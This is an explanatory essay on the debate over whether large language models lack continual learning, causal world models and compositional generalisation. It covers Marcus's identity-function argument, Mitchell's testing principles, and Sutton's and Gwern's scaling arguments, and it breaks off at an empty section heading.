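# Do current AI systems lack continual learning, causal models and compositional generalisation, and do their benchmark gains reflect interpolation?

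## How language models learn, and what the disputed terms mean

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as programs that write software or search the web for a user. LLMs' scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, have risen steeply within a few years, and researchers disagree about what the rise means. Critics, above all the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, argue that LLMs lack capacities central to human intelligence: learning from experience after training has ended, modelling what causes what, and recombining known parts in new ways. Critics also argue that the gains reflect interpolation, meaning that a model answers new questions by relying on their similarity to an ever larger stock of old ones. Researchers who favour scale (more data,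 more computing power, more reinforcement learning) reply that these capacities emerge as models are scaled up, or that machines do not need them in the human form.

The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what words mean. LLMs plainly learn, understand cause and generalise in a weak sense of each term, but whether they do so in a stronger sense is an open question.

### How developers make and use an LLM

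A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, which is a number that training adjusts. The largest models have over a trillion weights. Most current LLMs are transformers, a network design that uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the earlier words that matter most for predicting the next one.

Training begins with random weights. In the opening stage, pretraining, developers feed the network text from the web, books and code, often trillions of tokens of it, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues set out in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A token is a word or a fragment of one. At every position the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and an algorithm then nudges the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Nobody has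 to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers. Written as a formula, in the notation of *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the aim is to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ is the full set of weights. If the network gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds −0.69 to the sum. If it gave a probability of 0.01, the token adds −4.61, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. The formula has no term for truth, causes or rules of grammar, so if a network learns any of these, it does so because they help to predict text.

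The result, a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on a smaller set of instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning). They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the model's weights are adjusted to make higher-reward answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second network trained on pairs of answers that people have ranked. A newer variant uses verifiable rewards, which *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes as coming from a fixed rule that compares the model's output with a reference answer. This works for mathematics and code, where a program can check the output.

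According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from these later stages and from extra computation during use, and less from making models larger. Recent LLMs have learned from text and also practised on large numbers of problems with checkable answers. A critic can say that this practice merely enlarges the stock of familiar cases, and a proponent can say that it teaches methods, because both descriptions fit the training procedure equally well.

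Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. A user writes a prompt, the network produces one token, and the software appends that token to the text and feeds the whole text back in to produce the next one. The prompt can still change the model's behaviour. If it contains three worked examples of an unusual format, the model will often follow that format for a fourth case. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the weights don't change and the effect is gone when the next conversation starts from an empty prompt. A model can also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer and serves as working memory. Developers now train some models, called reasoning models, specifically to use this text well.

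LLMs are rarely used on their own. Van Duijn and colleagues use the word "harness" for the code that wraps around a model, builds its prompts, calls outside tools and keeps records. A claim that is false of the model alone can be true of the model with its harness.

### Three disputed capacities

Continual learning means acquiring and retaining new knowledge and skills over time without losing old ones. A bookkeeper in her first week at a firm has to ask which clients insist on a purchase-order number and which supplier always bills twice. By her sixth month, she handles these things without asking, has a feel for which irregularities are worth chasing, and still knows the bookkeeping she arrived with. An LLM that the firm has used for six months has the same weights as on the day of its release. What it can do with the firm's habits depends on text that a person or program puts into the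 prompt. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online publication Transformer, compares this to the situation of the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes. Continuing to train the model is not an easy fix, because new training can overwrite old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A causal model represents what causes what. A barometer falls before a storm, so anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict storms from barometers. But holding the needle in place will not prevent the storm. Someone with a causal model knows this without trying it, because in the model low air pressure causes both the storm and the reading. The difference between knowing the pattern and having a causal model matters for questions about interventions ("what if we forced the needle up?") and about what would have happened otherwise. The computer scientist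 Judea Pearl places both kinds of question on higher levels than questions about association. A language model's correct answer about barometers may not show that it has a causal model, because text contains many causal explanations and many writers have already given this one.

Researchers also use the related term "world model" in different senses. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell uses it to mean compressed models of how parts of the world work, which capture causal structure and can be run forward to make predictions. She borrows a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, with the solar system as its example. A look-up table holds answers to a fixed list of questions. A map of the planets shows which one is nearest the sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. Something like an orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, can predict that, but it can't show how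 Earth's orbit would change if the sun were five per cent heavier. That takes a simulator with the forces built in. The claim that LLMs have world models may therefore be true if it means a map and false if it means a simulator, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the claim.

Compositional generalisation is the handling of new combinations of parts and rules that were each learned separately. The standard example comes from Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*: a person who learns a new verb, "to dax", at once understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax". She has never met these phrases. She has met "twice" with other verbs, though, and she applies what it does there to the newcomer. The verb has to be an invented one, because with "jump" nobody could rule out that the learner had already come across "jump twice". (By now "dax twice" has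 itself appeared in published papers, so a fair test of a web-trained model needs a fresher word.)

### Two senses of interpolation

Most critics use "interpolation" loosely, to mean answering a case by relying on its close resemblance to training cases. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses a narrower, geometric sense, in which a prediction counts as interpolation only if the new point lies inside the convex hull of the training examples or on its edge. If the examples were pins in a board, the convex hull would be the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the outermost pins.

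A point can count as interpolation in one sense but not the other, since it may lie just outside the band but beside a pin, or well inside the band but far from every pin. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) argues that closeness to the training examples is the better guide to a network's accuracy. Below, "interpolation" has the loose sense unless stated otherwise.

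Nobody can tell from a benchmark score alone whether a model interpolates. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses addition to contrast a giant table of memorised sums with a general procedure for adding. Suppose the training data contain most of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A model that had only stored these sums would fail on the missing ones. A model that interpolated could answer a missing sum such as 47 + 35 by averaging the stored answers to 46 + 35 and 48 + 35, which are 81 and 83, to get 82. A model that carried digits as schoolchildren do would also get 82. These last two models would both score at or near 100 per cent on a benchmark of unseen two-digit sums, although the interpolating model has no general procedure for adding. Telling them apart requires a sum such as 4,312 + 7,559, for which the interpolating model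 has no stored neighbours to average.

The example also shows why "the test items were not in the training data" is a weaker defence than it sounds. With real LLMs, even this is often uncertain, because commercial developers seldom disclose their training data, which may include test questions or close equivalents. Researchers call this problem contamination. The limits of the training distribution, the range of cases from which the training examples come, are also unclear. In an interview, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell says she does not know how to talk about transfer to new areas when a model has been "trained on everything".

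### Why right and wrong answers can both mislead

Psychologists and linguists separate competence from performance, a distinction Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf adapt it to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who knows the material but panics performs badly despite having it.

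Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, is the best-known case of performance without the supposed competence. He answered sums by tapping his hoof, and many scientists believed that he could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled trials and found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been reading small, unconscious signals in people's faces. More questions of the same kind would only have strengthened the mistaken belief, because he would have kept answering correctly.

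A model can fail a test of an ability it has because something else interferes. Millière and Rathkopf describe several such obstacles. The test may demand an extra skill. For example, a test of whether a model tracks grammar may require it to report in words which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is the better sentence. A researcher can remove that demand by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) even suggests that an LLM's competence lies in those probabilities and its performance in its answers to prompts. The model may also lack room to work through a problem, as when a tester requires an immediate answer to one that takes ten steps. Or two mechanisms inside the network may compete, so that a memorised answer overrides a sound procedure.

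Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to LLMs almost entirely in one direction, doubting successes and taking failures at face value. The criticism seems fair, but if every failure can be blamed on an obstacle, no result can count against the ability. Anyone who claims that a model has an ability despite failing a test should therefore name the obstacle and predict that performance will recover once it is removed, so that others can check the claim.

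### Absent, weak, or achieved by other means

"LLMs don't really do X" may mean that they lack the capacity, or that the capacity is weak and works on short or familiar cases but fails on longer ones. People also sometimes say it of a model that does get the results, because it gets them in a different way than a human would.

An absent capacity and a weak one should produce different test results. If a model lacks compositional generalisation, for example, its success should depend on how closely the test resembles its training data. Its accuracy should fall to the level of guessing on combinations unlike any in that data, and neither clearer instructions nor a longer chain of thought should raise it. If the capacity is weak, accuracy on the same combinations should stay above guessing, decline gradually as they become longer or less familiar, and improve with better training or a longer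 chain of thought. A single failure is consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart takes a series of tests at increasing distance from the training data, with the difficulty otherwise held steady.

If a system has one of these abilities by "other means", it should succeed reliably on new cases, but by an unfamiliar route. Millière and Rathkopf call it mechanistic chauvinism to treat the unfamiliar route as disqualifying. They hold that what matters is whether the procedure is general, which seems right when the question is what a system can do. Continual learning is the hardest case. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from the way humans learn. The natural way to test this is with skills that are hard to capture in notes. A file can record which supplier bills twice,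 but a bookkeeper also has a feel for irregularities that she could not write down. Experimenters can test whether notes can replace that feel by measuring results, for the model with its harness as well as for the model alone.

A model's behaviour may not reveal how it reaches its answers, so some researchers look inside the network. If its internal activity correlates with, for instance, the position of pieces on a board, then the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, an experimenter can copy some of the activity from a run in which the model succeeds into a run in which it fails, and check whether the model then answers correctly. Van Duijn and colleagues regard this technique, called activation patching, as the step from correlation to a causal claim.

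### Kinds of evidence

The evidence in the dispute falls into seven kinds, and each suits a different question.

| Evidence | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | Derive what a given network design, or a given kind of data, allows | Is the capacity possible at all under the stated assumptions? |
| Controlled training experiments | Train networks on artificial tasks whose every training example they know | Can a network learn to combine parts that it met only separately, and after what training? |
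| Study of network internals | Record activity inside a trained network and alter it | What does the network represent, and does it use the representation? |
| Altered tests | Change the names, numbers or rules in familiar problems | Does success depend on the familiar form? |
| Searches of training data | Look for test items and close equivalents in the training text | How much of a score could come from resemblance? |
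| New tests | Write problems that no model can have met, or keep them secret | How far does success reach beyond known material? |
| Learning after deployment | Give a system a long run of tasks and track what it gains and loses | Does experience in use turn into lasting skill? |

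## Why Marcus and Mitchell say the capacities are missing

Marcus and Mitchell reach similar conclusions about LLMs through independent arguments. Marcus argues that people follow a kind of rule that a certain class of networks cannot learn. Mitchell argues that success on a test easily misleads scientists, and that closer experiments often show that a system relied on a shortcut when it seemed to have a general ability.

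### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In the 1980s a group of psychologists known as connectionists proposed to explain human thought with networks of simple units that learn from examples and contain no explicit rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), objected that people who can think one thought can also think closely related ones. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat, for example, can also think that the cat chased the dog. This is to be expected if the mind builds thoughts from reusable parts, because the same parts and the same way of combining them yield both thoughts. But a network could learn one without the other, so they argued that connectionism doesn't explain the pattern unless the network is merely the hardware on which a system of symbols runs. Lake and Baroni use the invented verb "to dax" to test machines for much the same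 property.

### The identity example

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, looked for a more precise version of the complaint. ("Eliminative" connectionists want to remove symbols and rules from the explanation of thought. Other connectionists use networks to show how a brain could implement them.) His central example is a rule that a child could follow. He gave a short version of it in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), whose third chapter, *Relations between Variables* (2003 edition), offers four examples and a question:

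| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

Nearly everyone answers 1111. They have inferred that the output is the same as the input, which mathematicians call the identity function, f(x) = x. But every example in the table ends in 0, so copying the first three digits and writing 0 at the end fits the examples equally well. That rule gives 1110. Read as binary numbers, the examples are all even and the test item is odd.

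Marcus trained a small network on numbers that all ended in 0. It went on to copy even numbers that it had never seen, so it had done more than memorise. Given 1111, it generally returned 1110. The cause lies in back-propagation, the standard algorithm for adjusting weights. For a connection that runs from an input unit $i$ to a later unit $j$, the change in weight is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, \delta_j \, a_i$$

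where $a_i$ is the activation of the input unit, $\delta_j$ is the share of the error that the algorithm assigns to unit $j$, and $\eta$ is a small constant that sets the size of the step. The last input digit is 0 in every training example, so $a_i$ is 0, and the change is 0 however large the error. Those connections keep the random values they started with. Meanwhile the last output unit has a target of 0 every time and learns to produce 0 whatever comes in. What the network learns about the other three digits does not help, because the algorithm adjusts the weights into each output unit without regard to the targets of the others. The network has no way to tell that all four columns should work alike.

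Marcus also reported this failure in a network that had seen the relevant input switched on, which was his answer to the objection that no learner could otherwise know what to do with it. An extra input set whether the network should copy a binary number or invert it, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. He trained it to invert all 16 four-digit numbers, but to copy only those ending in 0. Although the network had ample experience with a 1 in the last place, it could not copy 1111. He found the same failure in a network that predicted the next word of a sentence, the task developers now use to pretrain LLMs. After training on "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", it did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket", even when it had already seen the word in sentences such as "the bee sniffs the blicket".

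Marcus's general argument runs as follows.

1. People extend some rules to any instance whatever, including instances unlike those they learned from.
2. For the networks that psychologists were using, this would mean generalising outside the "training space", the set of inputs made up entirely of feature values that occurred somewhere in training.
3. Networks of this kind, trained by back-propagation, cannot extend a rule such as identity outside the training space.
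4. These networks therefore cannot explain how people extend such rules. An adequate explanation needs variables, which are placeholders for any item, and operations, such as copying, that work on whatever the placeholder holds.

In the example, 0110 lies inside the training space although it is not in the table, and 1111 lies outside because no example has a 1 in the last place. Marcus informally calls generalisation within the space interpolation and generalisation beyond it extrapolation. His interpolation covers more cases than the geometric kind, which is limited to the convex hull of the training points. If a network trains on 101 and 011, then 111 is inside Marcus's space, since each digit is a 1 in at least one example, but outside the convex hull, which is the line segment between the two training points. So Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun's finding that networks nearly always extrapolate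 in the geometric sense does not count against Marcus, because a network can do that without leaving his training space.

In a study of seven-month-old infants, Marcus and colleagues found evidence that people generalise this freely. The infants heard three-syllable "sentences" with a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", for two minutes. The experimenters then played sentences made of new syllables and measured how long the infants looked at a flashing light beside the speaker. They looked longer when a sentence broke the pattern ("wo fe fe") than when it kept it ("wo fe wo"). Other psychologists replied that the infants might be using a powerful kind of statistical learning rather than rules. This reply doesn't undermine the case against the networks, which depends only on people generalising in this way, but it does weaken the further claim that minds must use variables.

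### How far the 1998 argument reaches

Marcus distinguishes what a network can represent from what it can learn from examples, and the argument concerns learning. A network copies any number if each input digit connects only to its own output digit, with strength 1. Its wiring is then essentially that of a copying circuit in a computer chip. But back-propagation does not find those weights when the examples are all even numbers.

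The argument also does not cover every network. If a single unit represents the whole number, taking the value 7 for seven, then learning means adjusting one connection, and the network can learn to copy any number from a few examples. But such a network cannot learn arbitrary pairings, such as names with telephone numbers. In the preface to his book, Marcus wrote that the networks he criticised occupy "just a small corner" of the space of possible networks.

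LLMs probably don't belong in that category. The network that failed on "blicket" had a separate input unit for each word. An LLM receives an unfamiliar word as a sequence of fragments that appeared many times in its training data, and its attention mechanism gives it a way to repeat something from earlier in the text. We therefore can't predict how an LLM will complete "a blicket is a" from the algebra of inputs that are always 0.

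Marcus still extends the conclusion to LLMs. In an interview with Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*, he says that today's networks approximate functions without learning them, and that they work well close to the training set but break down far enough away from it. He cites tests of LLMs by six researchers at Apple as support. In 1998, by contrast, the failure he described followed from the equations of the learning algorithm, so it would have recurred in any network of the same class, however large. Tests of particular LLMs show how those models behaved, and later models may do better.

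If a later model did extend rules freely, Marcus could answer that its network had come to implement operations over variables, which is what he thinks brains do. In 1998 he said connectionists had to show that a successful model was not a covert symbol system. That demand is fair in a dispute about how minds work, but it doesn't affect whether LLMs can extend rules freely, because a network that implements variables has that capacity.

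### From variables to world models

Over the following two decades, Marcus turned from small models in psychology to the large networks that came to dominate AI. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he complained that these networks could not so far tell causes from correlations on their own. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed a research programme that gave internal models of the world a central place. The fullest recent statement of the argument is Marcus's *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025).

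Marcus defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of entities within some slice of the world. He gives the example of an ant that keeps a running record of its position as it wanders and can therefore walk straight home. A database of people and their addresses also counts, as does the inventory of a character in a video game. Mitchell's definition is stricter because it requires causal structure, so the address database would satisfy Marcus's definition but not hers. Marcus cares most that the record persists and that the program can find and change it. He complains that nobody can point to the place in an LLM where information about a given person is stored, or to a procedure for updating it. When ChatGPT called the American actor Harry Shearer British, although his Wikipedia page gives his birthplace as Los Angeles, Marcus took the error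 as a sign that no such record exists.

Marcus's main example is chess. Ordinary chess programs keep a representation of the board and update it after every move. An LLM is trained on the rules and a vast number of games, and it plays the opening decently because opening moves follow common sequences that it can continue from statistics alone. By the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, few of which appear in any record, and Marcus reports that LLMs then begin to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. In 2025, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to make illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another. Marcus concludes that LLMs never form a proper model of the board. More broadly, he says that they form no proper model of anything and work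 entirely by mimicry, though he grants that a network trained on the board game Othello may be an exception.

The chess games support a narrower claim. A model that can recite a rule and then break it has a real defect, because it has not connected the rule to its play. But an LLM that sees only a list of moves is playing blindfold, and people who play blindfold also lose track of pieces. An illegal move could mean that the model has no representation of the board, or that it has a poor one that decays during the game. An experimenter could test this by describing the full position in every prompt and seeing whether the illegal moves stop. It would also help to know how often the model makes illegal moves at each stage of the game, and how often a program that only imitates similar games does. Single blunders by models from 2025 do not give that rate.

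### The neurosymbolic remedy

Marcus proposes combining neural networks with classical AI, in which programmers write explicit symbols and rules. Researchers call such hybrids neurosymbolic. In Hoffmann's interview, Marcus compares the two halves to the fast, automatic thinking and the slow, deliberate thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He counts Stockfish, the leading chess program, as a hybrid because a neural network judges how good a position is, while ordinary code keeps track of the board and, as far as he can tell from the source code, generates the legal moves. He also classes AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as neurosymbolic.

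These programs show that explicit models and neural networks can work well together, but not how a machine could acquire an explicit model. Marcus wrote in his book that to extend rules freely, a system must keep variables distinct from their values, represent relations between variables, attach a value to a variable and apply operations to any value. It must also extract the relations from training examples, whereas Stockfish's programmers supplied the rules of chess themselves. Marcus conceded to Hoffmann that a hybrid "won't be sufficient" for a system that observes something and builds a structured representation of how it works.

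It is also unclear what counts as a hybrid, since an LLM whose harness lets it run a chess engine or query a database already combines a neural network with symbolic code. Marcus considers web search and similar tools only a partial workaround, because the model itself still has no stable record. But when judging what the whole system can do, whether it uses the record reliably matters more than where the record is stored.

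### Mitchell on concepts and analogy

Mitchell's interest in these questions began when she was a doctoral student of Douglas Hofstadter and worked on Copycat, a program that solved analogies between strings of letters. A typical problem was to change pqrs in the same way that abc had been changed to abd. The natural answer is pqrt. The rule "replace the last letter with d" also fits the example and gives pqrd, just as "copy three digits and write 0" fits Marcus's table. To prefer pqrt, a solver needs the concept of a successor in the alphabet and has to see that c and s play the same role in their strings. Mitchell thinks understanding in general works this way and depends on having abstract concepts and recognising where they apply in an unfamiliar situation.

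Mitchell bases her case on how people understand and learn, not on a theorem about networks. In an interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she said that making sense of novelty takes a world model or a collection of them, and that analogy is very much part of this. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), she gives a reason to expect LLMs to fall short: people actively seek information and intervene in the world, while an LLM learns by passively predicting the next token. She accepts that language, in the quantities used for training, contains an enormous amount of information about the physical and social world. Experiments therefore have to show how much of it an LLM can recover.

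Mitchell's sharper criticism is that the usual experiments are poor. One reason is that a test can contain a shortcut, a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer. In 2018, researchers reported that a network trained to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones was more likely to answer "malignant" if the photograph contained a ruler. Doctors had often put rulers beside lesions that turned out to be malignant. Its accuracy was high and would have stayed high on any number of photographs from the same source. Mitchell described another case to Quanta Magazine, in which an AI system scored well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still do the task when testers withheld the diagrams, because the wording of the questions was associated with the answers.

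Mitchell also thinks that a test made for people can fail to measure the broader ability it is meant to measure when a machine takes it. Psychologists call a test's accuracy in this respect its construct validity. An employer may be able to predict something about a law graduate's work from a bar examination score partly because no graduate has memorised a large part of the internet. An LLM may have done so, in which case the same score is a weaker basis for predicting its work.

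### Six principles for testing

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* (2025), based on her keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Mitchell proposes that AI researchers borrow methods from scientists who study babies and animals. Like AI systems, babies and animals cannot reliably explain how they think. The journal version is *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026).

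| Principle | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Watch for your own tendency to see human traits | A monkey that seems to smile is showing terror |
| Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls | Controlled trials exposed Clever Hans |
| Vary the test items | Letter puzzles still have an answer in an invented alphabet |
| Ask how the system gets its answers | Many young children can count before they know what the numbers mean as quantities |
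| Separate performance from competence | An infant who does not search for a hidden toy may still know that it exists |
| Study failures and publish negative results | GPT-4 makes more errors when the right answer is an unlikely string of words |

Mitchell also uses a dispute about infants to illustrate doubt and controls. In 2007 psychologists showed infants a wooden circle with googly eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the helper when offered the two puppets, and the experimenters concluded that infants prefer those who help others. In 2012 a second group noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the infants preferred the puppet that pushed the circle down, and when the circle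 bounced in both, they chose evenly. The psychologist who led the original study replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made the climber's goal harder to recognise. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

The original experimenters had run several controls and still missed the bounce. Mitchell complains that this kind of exchange is rare in AI research, where a laboratory reports an accuracy figure and reviewers call a later attempt to explain it away "incremental" and dismiss it. The objection also applies to negative findings, since a system may fail a critic's test because of an unnoticed confound, and her principle about competence allows for that. She has continued this work, and her publication list for October 2026 includes two papers accepted for that year's NeurIPS, one on separating performance from competence in abstract reasoning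 and one on how systems acquire skills in such tasks.

### Absent, or not there yet?

Marcus claimed that the networks of 1998 lacked the capacity, and the claim holds given his assumptions about how they encode inputs and learn. More training on the same even numbers would not have helped. He has never claimed that neural networks in general cannot have the capacity, since he thinks that some suitable network could implement operations over variables. His claim about LLMs falls between these two positions. He attributes their lack of explicit world models to their design, which suggests that scale will not fix it, but his evidence is a collection of errors by particular products. He has at least said that he would be impressed by an AI that could watch new films, absent from its training data, and answer questions about the characters' motives or the irony of a scene as reliably as an average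 viewer.

"Absent" fits Mitchell's view less well, because she describes a capacity that is present in some respects and missing in others, and she expresses no settled view on whether LLMs could acquire the rest. In March 2026 she told Riley that she did not think LLMs "yet" have the capacity to use world models and analogy to handle novelty, which leaves room for them to acquire it. She added that people are not all that general either and owe much of their generality to living among others. Her wording was stronger by the summer, when she wrote in The Yale Review that the uneven intelligence of LLMs "arguably results from the intrinsic limitations of LLMs". She also wrote that whatever world models they may have are "not like ours", which is compatible with LLMs getting results by other means. Around the same time, she told Quanta Magazine that current models combine ideas from different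 fields fairly well, and she was willing to call that creative when it works.

### From strange errors to a missing mechanism

Both critics point to how strange the errors are. Marcus says that no experienced human chess player would try to jump a queen over a knight. Mitchell stresses that LLMs make bizarre, unpredictable errors, and that their skill at one task is a poor guide to their skill at similar ones.

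A common reply is that people also make systematic errors, and nobody concludes that they cannot think. Marcus himself describes a 1996 experiment in which people pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the experimenters secretly distorted the feedback at one or two locations. The participants corrected their aim at those locations, but the correction faded quickly with distance. Critics expect this pattern from a system that interpolates, yet people can follow general rules in other tasks. Marcus sensibly concludes that how widely a learner generalises is an empirical question in each domain. The same should apply to LLMs, so their failure at chess would show little about how they handle grammar.

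The reply has limits, though. Psychologists have learned a great deal about mechanisms from errors. GPT-4's trouble with unlikely answers, for instance, is what one would expect from a system trained to predict text, and Mitchell, in her keynote essay, likens it to the biases that people retain from early evolution. Such errors show that one mechanism is at work, but it is harder to tell whether a better one is also present and sometimes overridden. Jean Piaget saw that infants under about nine months do not search for hidden objects, and concluded too quickly that they do not know the objects still exist. Many later psychologists have attributed the failure to search to memory or to the difficulty of coordinating a reach.

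Neither critic's argument rules out another possible cause. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, suggest that the abilities of AI systems are uneven because their training lacks a signal. Some brain functions, including lifelong learning and monitoring one's own thinking, shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. A network trained on what people write and do would learn these poorly, even if its architecture could support them. This is a hypothesis with a research programme attached. Unlike Marcus's view, it predicts that training that supplies the missing signal should remove the characteristic errors without any change to the kind of network.

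## Why scaling proponents expect the capacities to arrive

If a missing training signal explains the strange errors of LLMs, better training might remove them. Researchers who favour scale expect it to, for several reasons that people often conflate. Two are reasons to expect the capacities to arrive. General methods with more computing power have repeatedly overtaken structure that AI researchers built in by hand, and predicting text well enough may require a model of whatever produces the text. Proponents also argue that training can come to cover nearly every task that matters, and that critics demand of machines what people do not show either. If they are right about this, it matters less whether the capacities ever arrive in the human form.

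### General methods and more computing power

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues from 70 years of AI research that methods that can use ever more computing power eventually work best. According to Sutton, researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them. Then progress levels off, and a simpler method that exploits cheaper computing overtakes theirs. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Programs that combined search with learning from self-play had similar success in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that researchers should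 build in methods for finding structure rather than their own ideas about objects, space and symmetry.

Sutton would leave out things like Marcus's variables and operations. But he generalises from a few fields, and he doesn't specify which general method will acquire which capacity. Marcus can also interpret the examples differently. A chess program's search is an explicit procedure over board positions and legal moves, so he can count the program as evidence for symbols.

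The scaling hypothesis applies Sutton's outlook to neural networks. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, states that networks generalise better and show new abilities as they absorb more data and computing power. GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any earlier network, and the diminishing returns that many people had expected did not appear. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was struck by the unplanned abilities that GPT-3's developers reported. One was using a novel word in a sentence, a task similar to the one Marcus's 1998 network failed with "blicket".

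Behind the hypothesis is a regularity that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), likens to a law of physics. A network's average prediction error, or loss, falls as a power of the resources that go into training it. For computing power $C$, the relationship has the form

$$L(C) = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to measurements. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, ten times the computing power would cut the loss by about 11 per cent, and a hundred times would cut it by about 21 per cent. The formula covers average error only. A fall of 11 per cent could come from a better grasp of causes or from a larger stock of memorised names, so the curve can't tell anyone which capacities will appear. Marcus adds that such laws are observations, like Moore's law about computer chips, and that Moore's law ran out.

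Proponents of LLMs often cite Sutton, but he does not share their confidence. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that LLMs use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Patel suggested that an LLM could be the starting point for such a system. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that in practice people who start from human knowledge get locked into it.

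Sutton has also publicly praised Marcus for his criticism of LLMs, which R&D World describes as a reversal. It looks less like a reversal given that Sutton had already called, in his 2019 essay, for agents that can discover things as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have discovered. He also hasn't adopted Marcus's remedy, and told Patel that search and learning had "just totally won" against symbolic methods.

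### Prediction as a route to a model of the world

A web page might show a till receipt with six prices and a total. Addition is the best way to predict the total, so training that keeps lowering the loss should push a network towards adding. Proponents think the same holds for text that depends on physics or on people's motives. Patel suggested to Sutton that emulating trillions of tokens of text requires building a world model.

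Sutton disagreed, answering that an LLM predicts what a person would say, and that the person is the one with the model of the world. He added that an LLM isn't surprised in any meaningful sense, because it doesn't adjust when something unexpected happens. This is true of the weights once a model is in use, and it is a serious point about continual learning. It is a weaker objection to the claim about world models, because much text records what happened after somebody acted, such as laboratory reports or online threads in which a programmer tries a fix and describes the result. Predicting that text means predicting outcomes, though only as people reported them.

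A bigger gap in the argument is that lower loss cannot favour a general rule over a shortcut that fits the data equally well. In Marcus's table of binary numbers, always ending in 0 fitted the examples as well as true copying did. Sutton told Patel much the same about current systems: training finds a solution to the problems in the data, but if several solutions fit, nothing in the algorithm favours the one that generalises well. Prediction therefore leads to a general procedure only where the data rule out the shortcuts. One odd number in Marcus's table would have ruled out that shortcut, and a bigger collection of text contains more such exceptions, so scale could help. Experiments have to establish whether enough exceptions exist for causes, or for unusual combinations of familiar parts.

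Alexander makes the argument from biology. He suspects that the brain also starts by predicting patterns, and that some of its deeper layers eventually come to resemble logic. He thinks evolution had time to enlarge the brain in the roughly five million years separating people from chimpanzees, but not to produce a fundamentally new design. He put himself "close to 50-50" on this and objected that Marcus treated the question as settled.

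### Bringing every useful task into training

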